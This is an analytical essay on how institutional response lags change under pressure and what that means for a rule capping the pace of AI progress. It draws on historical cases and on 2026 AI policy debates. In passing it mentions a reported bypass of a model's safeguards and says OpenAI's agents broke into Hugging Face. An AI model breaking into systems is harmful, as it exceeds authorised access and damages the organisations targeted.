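The clearest exception came in June 2026, when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and the related Mythos 5. The head of Amazon had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw both models and imposed the controls when the company refused. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it removed public access worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two weeks later, on 30 June, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy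 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

This response was fast and binding but not very well designed. White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's most capable models, which security experts said might be impossible. Members of both parties asked what its legal basis was, and a company sued after its Canadian developers lost access. The episode was shorter than the FDA's seven-week experiment with unreviewed antibody tests.

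Some fast binding rules have relied on existing powers or a bill already in progress rather than emergency improvisation. In October 2023, also 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden used existing powers to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The EU's amending law also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. Lawmakers added this ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal after people used xAI's Grok chatbot to make such images around the turn of the year. It took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok incident. The ban was narrow and popular, and lawmakers could attach it to a bill that already had to pass by August.

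Some voluntary responses were slow. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government centre test their unreleased models, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not follow until May 2026, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out 14 months after the summit that commissioned it.

Officials seem to respond faster when they already have a suitable power, and this seems to predict speed better than whether the response is binding. Alabama's attorney general, Biden and the Commerce Department all used powers they had. Even a request can work if a company depends on the government's goodwill. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority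 to stop a release, but that ignoring the request would have worsened Anthropic's already poor relationship with it.

### Politics or pace?

These dates may also have depended more on politics than on how fast AI was improving. Within one week in July 2026, American lawmakers introduced bills to put new duties on AI developers and the EU's postponement took effect, although both were dealing with the same technology. The late standards were probably not the only reason for the EU's delay, since dozens of European business leaders had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the Act.

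The US federal government even loosened its AI policy as AI sped up. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it, and nothing binding replaced it. The repeal suggests that faster AI does not automatically produce a faster legal response.

But the pace did influence the same administration later. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview. In May the White House drafted and then shelved an order asking companies to submit advanced models for review before release. Trump signed a voluntary version on 2 June, and the export controls followed about two weeks later. The administration had opposed AI regulation, but it began restricting models within about two months of that briefing.

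The trigger can also be something only loosely related to AI's abilities. In September, three senators from both parties were working on a safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the talks, they were doing so mainly because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears about AI. Technology that changes faster may produce more scandals and resignations, but nobody can predict which one will lead a legislature to act.

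Elections add a delay unrelated to technology. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined worries about AI with complaints about data centres' use of electricity and water, so it doesn't show how many people wanted safety laws. The vote came less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack had happened in January 2027, voters would have waited almost two years for the next congressional election.

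## What separates compression from breakdown

Some of the institutions in the previous seven sections got faster under pressure, while others slowed down or abandoned their checks. The table shows one measure from each case. The ratio is the lag under pressure divided by the normal lag, so a ratio below one means a faster response. "Unknown" marks gaps in the evidence.

| Case | Normal lag | Lag under pressure | Ratio | Errors | Earlier preparation | Did the target stand still? |
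|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop prices, Buenos Aires | 6.3 months | 0.2 months | 0.03 | Wider spread of prices for the same good | Unknown | No |
| War production (Liberty ships) | 244 days | About 42 days | 0.17 | Some cracked hulls | Military planning between the wars | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 10 years or more | 11 months | 0.09 or less | Main claims held up | Spike design, modified mRNA, emergency law | Mostly |
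| Reactor construction permits | About 12 months | Over 18 months | Over 1.5 | Weak environmental rules, open safety questions | Little; cooling tests ran late | No |
| Unemployment benefits | 93% of first payments within 21 days | 62% within 21 days | Unknown | Fraud took 11–15% of benefits | New software in some states | Yes for ordinary claims, no for new programmes |
| Open-source software flaws | 85% fixed within 90 days | At most 39% fixed after 164 days | Unknown | Unknown for the fixes | Agreed disclosure deadlines | No |
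| EU AI Act | 23 and 52 months for two other laws | 39 months | 0.75–1.7 | Legislators postponed many duties | A bill already in progress | No |

The ratios vary in quality. The 244 days is the figure for the first Liberty ship, not a peacetime average, and the EU's normal lag is based on two laws. To turn a ratio into an elasticity, we also need to know how much the pace rose. We have both figures only for the shops, whose elasticity was between one half and two thirds, and for the reactor permits, where it was between −0.2 and −0.5.

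Possible explanations for the pattern include a single overriding priority, a fixed target, prepared tools, spare capacity, money, reversible decisions and a single decision-maker. The table alone isn't enough to choose between them, because seven explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only seven rows. Contrasts within one case are more useful because more of the circumstances stay the same.

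### Priority and spare capacity

Giving one case priority helps that case, as the FDA's vaccine reviews showed, but partly at the expense of others in the queue. NIST made room for the flaws that attackers are using by no longer scheduling most of the others. Having many urgent cases doesn't always cause a breakdown, though. The FDA authorized well over a hundred diagnostic tests within months.

The evidence on spare capacity is mixed. The nuclear reviewers apparently had enough spare capacity in 1965 to absorb much of their extra work, while the unemployment offices had very little before the pandemic. Yet the American aircraft plants under the most strain raised their productivity the most, because they could hire and reorganize.

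The queueing model in the first section may be too optimistic about overload, since it assumes that staff keep working at full speed however long the queue gets. James G. Miller, who directed a mental health research institute at the University of Michigan, thought output would eventually fall. His *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology* (1960) drew on more than a thousand articles and argued that everything from cells to groups of people showed similar performance curves.

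Miller and Miller (1992), in *Applications of Living Systems Theory*, describe the experiments that tested this. Specialists fed information at increasing rates into single nerve fibres from frogs, the optic tracts of white rats, people working alone, groups of three, and laboratory "organizations" of nine. In one such organization, four people watched separate streams of visual signals and passed them to two teammates, who relayed them to two people in another room. Those two forwarded the signals to a third person there, who compared them and recorded a decision. At every level, output rose with input, levelled off, and then fell towards zero. The maximum output rate decreased with each step up from nerve fibre to organization.

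A backlog grows faster if overload also reduces output. The office in the first section could process 100 cases a month, and with 150 arriving, its backlog reached 600 after a year. If overload had cut its output to 80, the backlog would have reached 840. Even if arrivals then dropped to 90, the backlog would keep growing by 10 cases a month for as long as output stayed at 80.

Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, reviewed this research and found weaknesses in the theory. Miller had borrowed the idea of channel capacity from communication engineering, where it means the most a channel can carry using the best possible code. Nobody could show that the people in the experiments used such a code, so exceeding that capacity couldn't explain why they broke down. Practice also changed the results. In one experiment, people reacted more slowly to a light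 when there were four possible lights than when there were two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. Taylor still accepted that overload happens outside the laboratory, and cited an account of information processing breaking down at the American Stock Exchange in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled.

Miller's nine-person organizations couldn't hire anyone, turn work away or redesign the task, so they probably broke down sooner than a real office would. Among the seven cases, the Atomic Energy Commission comes closest to that breakdown. It issued fewer permits after 1968 while applications kept arriving, but the applications had also become harder to review. NIST's output, by contrast, was still rising in 2025 as its backlog grew.

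### Familiar work and prepared tools

An institution can fall behind even when its task stays the same, as the unemployment staff did despite knowing how to judge an ordinary claim. In Buenos Aires the right price kept changing, and shops sped up, because a manager has nothing new to learn before raising a price again. Changing demands seem to do the most harm when each change requires new knowledge. The Atomic Energy Commission shortened its environmental reviews considerably after a court clarified what they required, but its safety reviews, which needed knowledge about large reactor cores that nobody yet had, stayed almost as long.

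The most consistent evidence is for having tools ready in advance. Vaccine developers already had most of a design, states with modern software started new benefits sooner, and officials who already had the legal power to act on AI used it within weeks. But preparing for one job helped little with another. The FDA had a template for diagnostic tests but not for antibody tests. New York and Tennessee paid claims on time before the pandemic but fell behind during it.

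### Money and experience

Money shortened the vaccine trials and paid for the aircraft plants to reorganize, but it seems to have done much less for the unemployment offices. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, suggest a reason, although their subject was why companies struggle to copy rivals. They compare a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. The firm can turn up the tap (its research spending) at any moment, but the bath takes time to fill, and it leaks because know-how goes out of date.

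They argue that haste also wastes some of the money, an effect they call time compression diseconomies. Suppose one firm spends $10 million a year on research for four years, and another spends $20 million a year for two. Both spend $40 million, but the second ends up with less know-how. To learn as much in half the time, it must spend more than $20 million a year, which is more than double the first firm's annual spending. The total cost also rises, but we can't tell from the argument by how much, and it needn't double.

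The reasoning is that returns diminish when a firm keeps adding money and people but not time. MBA students, for example, may learn less in a one-year programme than in a two-year one, even if everything except time is doubled. For evidence, Dierickx and Cool cite research on industrial R&D from the 1960s, but they acknowledge that many assets don't behave this way. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) uses a simulation to show that the loss from rushing also depends on how much an organization can absorb.

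The seven cases can't test the claim about cost, because we don't know what the same responses would have cost at normal speed. But they fit the bathtub analogy fairly well. States could quickly hire people to answer telephones, but not people experienced in judging disputed claims, and no budget could have given nuclear reviewers years of experience with thousand-megawatt reactors. Dierickx and Cool add that a firm with a lot of know-how finds it easier to gain more, which may help explain why earlier coronavirus research was so valuable in 2020.

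This suggests that most of the institutions in the table that sped up did so by skipping a wait or buying what they lacked. Shops had been waiting until a price was worth changing, vaccine companies had been finishing one trial phase before paying for the next, and shipyards needed cranes and workers. The other institutions lacked experience, agreement or knowledge, which more money couldn't produce quickly.

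The account is useful only if people can identify the missing ingredient in advance, as they did in at least two cases. In its plan for the 2020 fiscal year, Arizona reported that it was short of staff for disputed claims. In 1966, before the Atomic Energy Commission issued most of the permits, its advisers warned about meltdowns in large reactors.

### Agreement and reversibility

A single decision-maker is usually faster than a group, which is one reason browser developers can act sooner than lawmakers. But a body that doesn't need anyone else's consent can still slow down for other reasons. The Atomic Energy Commission could issue permits without asking Congress, yet its reviews got slower.

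People can also decide faster if they can change their minds later, as shops do with prices. But that is a reason to move faster only if someone can also undo the decision's effects, which can be hard even when the decision is easy to reverse on paper. States could demand fraudulent unemployment payments back, but they had recovered hardly any of the money by the spring of 2023. The Atomic Energy Commission could leave safety questions open until a reactor needed its operating licence, but by then the utility had built most of the plant.

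The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner expect governments to respond too little for long periods and then too much. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) examined yearly inflation-adjusted changes in categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003. If a government responded to the combined weight of many signals, these changes should follow a bell curve, because adding many independent influences tends to produce one. The real budget had far more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would have. Other researchers found the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts.

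Jones and Baumgartner blame limited attention. They simulated a decision-maker who responds to five random signals. The decisions came close to a bell curve when all five signals had equal weight (kurtosis 2.94), but looked more like the real budget when one signal had 80 per cent of the weight (kurtosis 5.65). Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme changes are more common. They argue that real leaders also fixate on one indicator until they can no longer ignore the others, "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting".

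The need for agreement makes this worse, because people take the trouble to reach agreement only when the signal is strong. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that this friction increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern, since its sponsors introduced it quickly but it then stalled.

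The statistical argument isn't conclusive. It works only if the signals are fairly independent, but a war or pandemic changes many of them at once, so some of the largest budget changes may be proportionate responses to large events. Combining stable programmes with volatile ones can also produce too many tiny and enormous changes. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014) found the pattern "highly robust", but that doesn't establish its cause.

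Some of the seven cases do include abrupt swings. In early 2020 the FDA went from being too strict with virus tests to too lax with antibody tests within weeks. The Atomic Energy Commission let its cooling tests fall behind schedule for years, then issued interim rules within months of the bad results.

Jones and Baumgartner expect steadier adjustment where mistakes bring quick penalties. This may be why shops are such a favourable case, since a shop with the wrong price soon loses money.

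### Are lags shrinking anyway?

Lags may also have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to pace. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses data on 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, after their invention. The paper infers each adoption date from how growth in a technology's use slowed over time, because growth has already flattened in countries that adopted early. This method dates the American adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent.

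The average adoption lag was 47 years, but it fell by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Half the countries took about a century to adopt railways or steam and motor ships, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers or the internet. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extended the analysis to 31 technologies and 139 countries, and found an average lag of 41 years and a similar decline.

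A trend toward shorter lags doesn't show that lags respond to the pace of technological change. Transport, schooling and communications also improved over those two centuries, and they could have shortened lags even if technology had advanced at a constant rate. To show a response, we need to see lags shorten when the pace rises and lengthen again when it falls, as the time between price changes did in the euro area after 2022. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950, and left the causes to later work.

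Some of the decline may come from the data. A technology invented in 1973 can hardly show a lag of more than thirty years in records that end in 2003, because countries that adopted it after 2003 are left out. The decline is probably real, though, because it had already begun among older technologies such as railways and the telegraph, for which the cutoff is less of a problem.

The adoption lag also measures how quickly people start using a technology, not how quickly regulators and courts respond. If a technology spreads in 15 years instead of a century, these institutions have to deal with faster change, but the adoption figures don't show whether they respond any sooner. A country can also adopt a technology early and use it very little. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer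 to those of rich countries, while the gap in how widely people eventually used the technologies had grown.

A slow trend toward shorter lags can't explain the table. The shipyards of the 1940s sped up and the unemployment offices of 2020 slowed down, the opposite of what such a trend would produce. The changes were also too fast. A decline of 4.3 years per decade is about a tenth of the average adoption lag, but the typical life of a price in Mexico fell by more than two thirds within months.

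### Choosing dramatic cases

A more serious problem is that people study cases like a record-breaking vaccine or a collapse in benefit payments because their outcomes were extreme. Someone who compares only these cases will overestimate both how often institutions speed up or break down and how well any one explanation predicts the result.

Suppose 100 institutions face a surge, and 50 of them have prepared. Ten speed up sharply, 8 of them prepared, and 10 break down, 2 of them prepared. The other 80, half of them prepared, carry on much as before, and nobody writes about them. A historian who studied only the 20 dramatic cases would find that 8 of the 10 prepared institutions sped up, when the true figure is 8 of 50. Preparation would still help, since only 2 of the 50 unprepared institutions sped up, but most prepared institutions wouldn't speed up.

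Hindsight adds to the bias. After a success, researchers trace the earlier work that made it possible, as they did with the 2005 work on modified mRNA. They have much less reason to look for preparations that nobody used.

A researcher could build a fair sample by selecting agencies for their surge in caseload, regardless of the outcome. The sample could include every public agency in several countries whose records show that its caseload doubled within two years. The researcher would then follow each agency for the same length of time, apply the same endpoint, and count those that never responded. Most cases would probably be unremarkable, such as passport offices that hired some temporary staff and handled the summer demand.

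Some of the evidence within the cases already comes close to this. Every American state faced the 2020 surge in unemployment claims, and auditors could compare good offices with bad ones. The Argentine records cover 506 goods and services regardless of what happened to their prices. This is another reason to trust contrasts within a case more than contrasts between cases. But even a complete sample of states covers only one surge, under one set of federal rules, and a researcher chose that surge because it was enormous.

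### How long emergency speed lasts

The seven cases don't show how long an institution can keep working at emergency speed. Most of the fast responses ended when the emergency did. FDA staff worked around the clock on the full approval of the Pfizer vaccine, but that review took only 97 days. The longest fast response in the table, the United States mobilization, lasted about five years, and the country had already begun to cut back munitions in the second half of 1943.

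Miller and Miller describe a theory by the ecologist Howard Odum that would make this normal. He thought successful systems, including societies and economies, usually run at a moderate rate to save energy and use their full power only when they have to compete. Shops may be an exception, because changing a price costs so little that they can keep doing it for as long as inflation lasts.

When an institution speeds up by borrowing staff from other work, the backlog in that other work grows with the length of the emergency. Suppose an office receives 90 cases a month, can process 100, and moves a fifth of its staff to something urgent. It can then process only 80, so its backlog grows by ten cases a month. After six months the backlog is 60, and once the staff return, the office needs another six months to clear it. After a three-year emergency, clearing the backlog would take another three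 years. If the emergency became permanent, the backlog would keep growing unless the office hired more people or dropped some of its work.

The people whom speed harms or puts at risk are often not the ones who benefit from it. *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) repeats Baumgartner and Jones's argument that limited attention inevitably means too much attention to a few issues and too little to most. People with complicated unemployment claims could wait months while simple claims went through quickly, and people who rely on less prominent software lost NIST's routine analysis of its flaws. Sailors risked crossing the Atlantic in ships that yards had built in six weeks.

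In open-source software, volunteers do much of the work of checking reports and writing fixes. Within weeks of the start of Project Glasswing, some had asked Anthropic to slow down. If they quit, their projects will lose people who know the code, and even a generous donor would need years to replace that experience.

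## What the answer does to an AI pacing rule

A pacing rule sets a maximum rate at which AI capabilities may grow. Anyone who bases that rate on past institutional lags has to make an assumption about how those lags will change as AI speeds up. The simplest rule keeps the amount of change during one lag below a tolerable limit. The pace it permits can be several times faster or slower depending on the lag's elasticity, which is how strongly the lag responds to the pace of change.

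### Deriving the limit

Suppose an institution's lag was L when the technology changed at pace p, so the change per lag was pL. Let R be the tolerable change per lag divided by pL. If R is 2, people could have coped with twice as much change per lag as they faced. If R is one half, they faced twice as much as was tolerable.

Now let the technology change x times as fast. With a constant elasticity e, the lag becomes L × x^(−e), and the new change per lag is

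xp × L × x^(−e) = pL × x^(1−e).

This stays within the limit as long as x^(1−e) is no more than R. If e is below 1, the fastest permitted pace, as a multiple of the past pace, is

x = R^(1/(1−e)).

| Elasticity | Permitted pace, R = 2 | Lag at that pace | Permitted pace, R = 1/2 | Lag at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | about 1.7 | 1.15 | about 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
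| 2/3 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4 |

All the figures are multiples of the past pace or the past lag. If R is 2 and lags are fixed, the technology may go twice as fast. If institutions instead respond to faster change as strongly as shops did to inflation, with an elasticity of two thirds, the technology may go eight times as fast, because the lag falls to a quarter.

Small errors in the inputs can produce large errors in the permitted pace. With R at 2, raising the elasticity from two thirds to 0.8 raises the permitted pace from 8 to 32. Overestimating R by 10 per cent raises the permitted pace by 10 per cent if lags are fixed, but by 33 per cent at an elasticity of two thirds. R is also partly a moral judgment, since it depends on how much harm people should accept while they wait for a response.

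The baseline pace also has to come from AI itself. Reactor orders and AI capabilities have no common unit, so the history of reactor licensing can suggest an elasticity but not a baseline pace for AI. The choice of unit matters within AI too. If the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete doubles every year, the pace is constant when measured in doublings per year but keeps rising when measured in hours added per year.

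### Slower technology, slower institutions

The right-hand half of the table applies if the past change per lag was already too much. If lags are fixed, halving the pace of technology halves the change per lag. If lags are partly triggered, institutions also slow down when technology does. At an elasticity of two thirds, technology has to slow to an eighth of its past pace to get the same reduction, because institutions then take four times as long to respond.

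A milder slowdown also achieves less than it seems to if institutions also adapt more slowly when technology slows. Halving the pace cuts the amount of change during each lag by 50 per cent if lags are fixed, but by only 29 per cent at an elasticity of one half and 21 per cent at two thirds. Slowing the pace works best on an overloaded institution, because it also shortens the queue. At an elasticity of minus one quarter, the cut is 58 per cent.

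Institutions would slow down because officials would see fewer incidents and feel less pressure. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that for years most policymakers saw no need for more than a hands-off approach, because AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. He wrote that they became much more open to acting once Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security. If AI had advanced half as fast, they would probably have changed their minds later. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

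A slowdown can therefore satisfy the rule and still leave some people worse off, because the change per lag doesn't measure how long people suffer from problems the technology has already caused. If an institution would normally take three years to address a harm AI is already causing, and the lag grows fourfold, the people harmed wait twelve years.

Safety researchers, however, don't need a scandal to start work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. The nuclear reviewers of the 1960s similarly had no large reactors to learn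 from. On this view, a slowdown is most useful once the technology is advanced enough to study but not yet too dangerous.

People can also plan how to use the time a slowdown gives them. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as the source for the claim that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count comes from the company and doesn't show how serious the issues were, but the delay is an example of a slowdown in which safety effort went up.

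### Why an elasticity of one removes the limit

When the elasticity is one, doubling the pace of technology halves the lag, so the same amount of change happens during each lag at any pace. If that amount was tolerable in the past, every pace is tolerable, but if it wasn't, slowing the technology doesn't help.

Real lags can't keep shrinking like this. The imaginary regulator in the first section waited nine years before acting, then needed a year for drafting and hearings at any pace, with a new product generation every five years. At x times that pace, the lag is 9/x + 1 years and x/5 generations appear each year, so the change per lag is

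(x/5) × (9/x + 1) = 1.8 + 0.2x generations.

Waiting for evidence always adds 1.8 generations to the delay, and drafting adds more as the pace rises. If people can tolerate a delay of four generations, twice the original two, the technology can go 11 times as fast. If they can tolerate only one, no slowdown is enough, because the regulator doesn't begin until 1.8 generations have passed. To meet that limit, the regulator would have to start work on less evidence.

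The same regulator shows the danger of using the formula outside the range where the elasticity was measured. Over the first tenfold rise in pace, its average elasticity is about 0.72. If people could tolerate ten times the original change per lag, the formula would permit a pace almost 3,900 times the original, but the true limit is 91 times.

Overload also restores a limit. The office in the first section could process 100 cases a month and had an average of one case on hand when 50 arrived. That average is the change per lag, because it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in the system. If people tolerate an average of two cases on hand, arrivals can rise to 67 a month, about a third more than before. If they tolerate 99, arrivals can rise to 99 a month. Arrivals can't stay at double the original rate, however large a backlog people tolerate.

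### What the proposals assume about lags

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They argue that people are hard to speed up and that many institutions have "rigid schedules". This implies that lags would barely shorten as technology sped up (an elasticity close to zero), so about ten times as much change would occur during each lag. They compare the speed-up to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

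MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 compressed tenfold, into 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. His remark is evidence more about the quality of rushed decisions than about the length of lags. Leaders in a crisis can usually decide sooner if they must, but a measure of the lag alone would count a fast decision as successful adaptation even if it was a bad one. Some schedules are also less rigid than they look. Mexican schools, for example, changed their prices out of season in 1995. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose designing institutions and building decision-making tools before the acceleration.

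The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the pace. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly people and organizations can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric power because they had to reorganize around it. If the pace of adoption is what matters, slow institutions delay the spread of the technology as well as the response to it, which partly limits how much changes during each lag. A cap on AI research would then be much less necessary.

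This is persuasive for uses that an institution has to choose to adopt, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic system. It is weaker where AI affects people who never adopted it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having to install them, and software maintainers received a flood of AI-found flaws whether or not they used AI.

Amodei's June essay contains all three kinds of lag, and no single elasticity can describe them all. He treats the several years Congress can take to act as nearly fixed. Visible danger has been a trigger, making policymakers more willing to act. He also worries about capacity at the drug regulators. A typical drug candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" it with new candidates unless the agencies reform.

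For drugs, Amodei wants to speed up the regulators. He suggests they decide now what it would take to accept AI predictions in place of slow experiments, such as toxicity tests on several animal species. He also expects better drugs to need smaller trials. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But the vaccine trials of 2020 needed two months of follow-up for side effects, even though the vaccines worked extremely well.

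According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his September essay favoured checkpoints for AI itself. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or deploying it. This avoids forecasting the lag, because the developer can't proceed until the safety work is done. But the developer has to wait only for that work, so courts, schools and legislatures could fall behind even if it passed every checkpoint.

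*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic will start with 14 days. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, a chain of models each building the next could produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait.

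A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as development speeds up. If each generation takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the build to 30 days, the same wait cuts the pace by three quarters. But the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and developers could keep using older models in the meantime. It also helps slow institutions little. The EU took 39 months to pass its AI Act, long enough for about 13 generations at 90 days each.

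Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise a problem that the simple rule leaves out. They think it plausible that a transition does more harm the faster it happens, though they don't estimate the effect. Some economists believe this happened when Chinese imports quickly displaced American workers in the 2000s. If harm does rise with speed, the tolerable change per lag would fall as the pace rose. A faster pace could then do more harm even if the lag shrank in full proportion, so an elasticity of one wouldn't remove the limit.

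They do estimate whether AI's acceleration could sustain itself. In their model, it could if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough figure so far is 9 per cent, which is probably too high for the period it covers, but they expect the true figure to be rising. If AI crosses the threshold, its pace could soon exceed any at which a lag has been measured. METR, the nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November that those models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Doubling the pace would double the amount of change during each lag if lags were fixed, and raise it by about 26 per cent at an elasticity of two thirds.

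Public opposition could slow AI without any pacing rule. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that local resistance stopped in the first three months of 2026. Like slow adoption, such opposition affects the pace of AI as well as the lag. But residents who object to a data centre's electricity use may have no effect on how safely its owner trains models.

### Could AI speed the institutions up?

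A common reply is that institutions will have AI too, so their lags will shrink as it improves. Software companies already use AI to write fixes much faster, and legislatures could use it to summarise evidence or compare drafts.

How much AI helps depends on the part of the lag it can't shorten. Suppose a new rule takes 36 months, with 24 for research and drafting and 12 for consultation and votes. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 14.4 months, and the technology could move 2.5 times as fast without changing more during each lag. Even if research and drafting took no time, the technology could move only three times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help significantly, but they expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

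Unlike a triggered lag, this kind of help depends on how good AI is, not on how fast it is improving, so lags could keep shrinking even at a steady pace. A pacing rule based on a lag from 2023 would then become stricter than necessary. Slowing AI would also delay the better tools, though officials could spend the time learning to use the ones they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI.

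AI also adds to the institutions' work, as curl's maintainers and the lawyers who draft House bills have found. The lag shrinks only if AI saves institutions more work than it creates.

### Objections to pacing

Some critics think a modest slowdown is far too little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with confidence. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. On this view, the most important lag is the time needed to gain that knowledge, and a 90-day delay would make little difference. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg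 Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Others refuse to slow down at all because they fear losing a race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A country's lead over its rivals therefore also limits how much it is willing to slow down, and this limit may not be compatible with the one based on lags. Lifland wants an international agreement because he thinks the American lead is much shorter than the necessary slowdown.

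Some people doubt that AI companies are sincere about slowing down. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world might need a way to slow AI and let society catch up, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic has since delayed a model, but only by 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay it recommends for everybody.

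Even supporters disagree about what they are asking for. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one who had no idea how to measure a speed limit. Another, the policy writer Dean Ball, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. In the rule's terms, Ball seems to think R is above one, while Lifland thinks it is far below one.

### Choosing a pace when the lags are uncertain

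Policymakers could handle the uncertainty in several ways, and each needs different measurements.

| Approach | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|
| Use a range of elasticities | Lags of similar institutions at two or more paces, including those that never responded; the tolerable change per lag |
| Use separate lags for binding and voluntary responses | Both lags from the same starting event; how many developers each response covers; whether they comply |
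| Start at one pace and revise it | Backlogs, the age of unfinished cases, independently checked error rates, harms that nobody is addressing |

The two institutional histories with usable figures give elasticities from about −0.5, for reactor permits, to two thirds, for shop prices. Across that range, the permitted pace runs from 1.6 to 8 times the past pace if R is 2, and from 0.63 down to 0.125 times if R is one half. The cautious assumption is that institutions respond badly to pressure when there is room to speed up, but that they respond well when the technology has to slow down, because they will then relax the most. If R is exactly one, the permitted pace equals the past pace whatever the elasticity. A policymaker who knows little about lags therefore risks least by staying close to a pace that institutions have already managed.

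Using separate lags for voluntary and binding responses would help because voluntary ones come much sooner. The White House Accord took 75 days and the EU's duties on general-purpose models took 32 months, though these are counted from very different kinds of event. With fixed lags and the same tolerance, a pace based on the EU figure would be 13 times slower than one based on the Accord. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on slower, binding ones.

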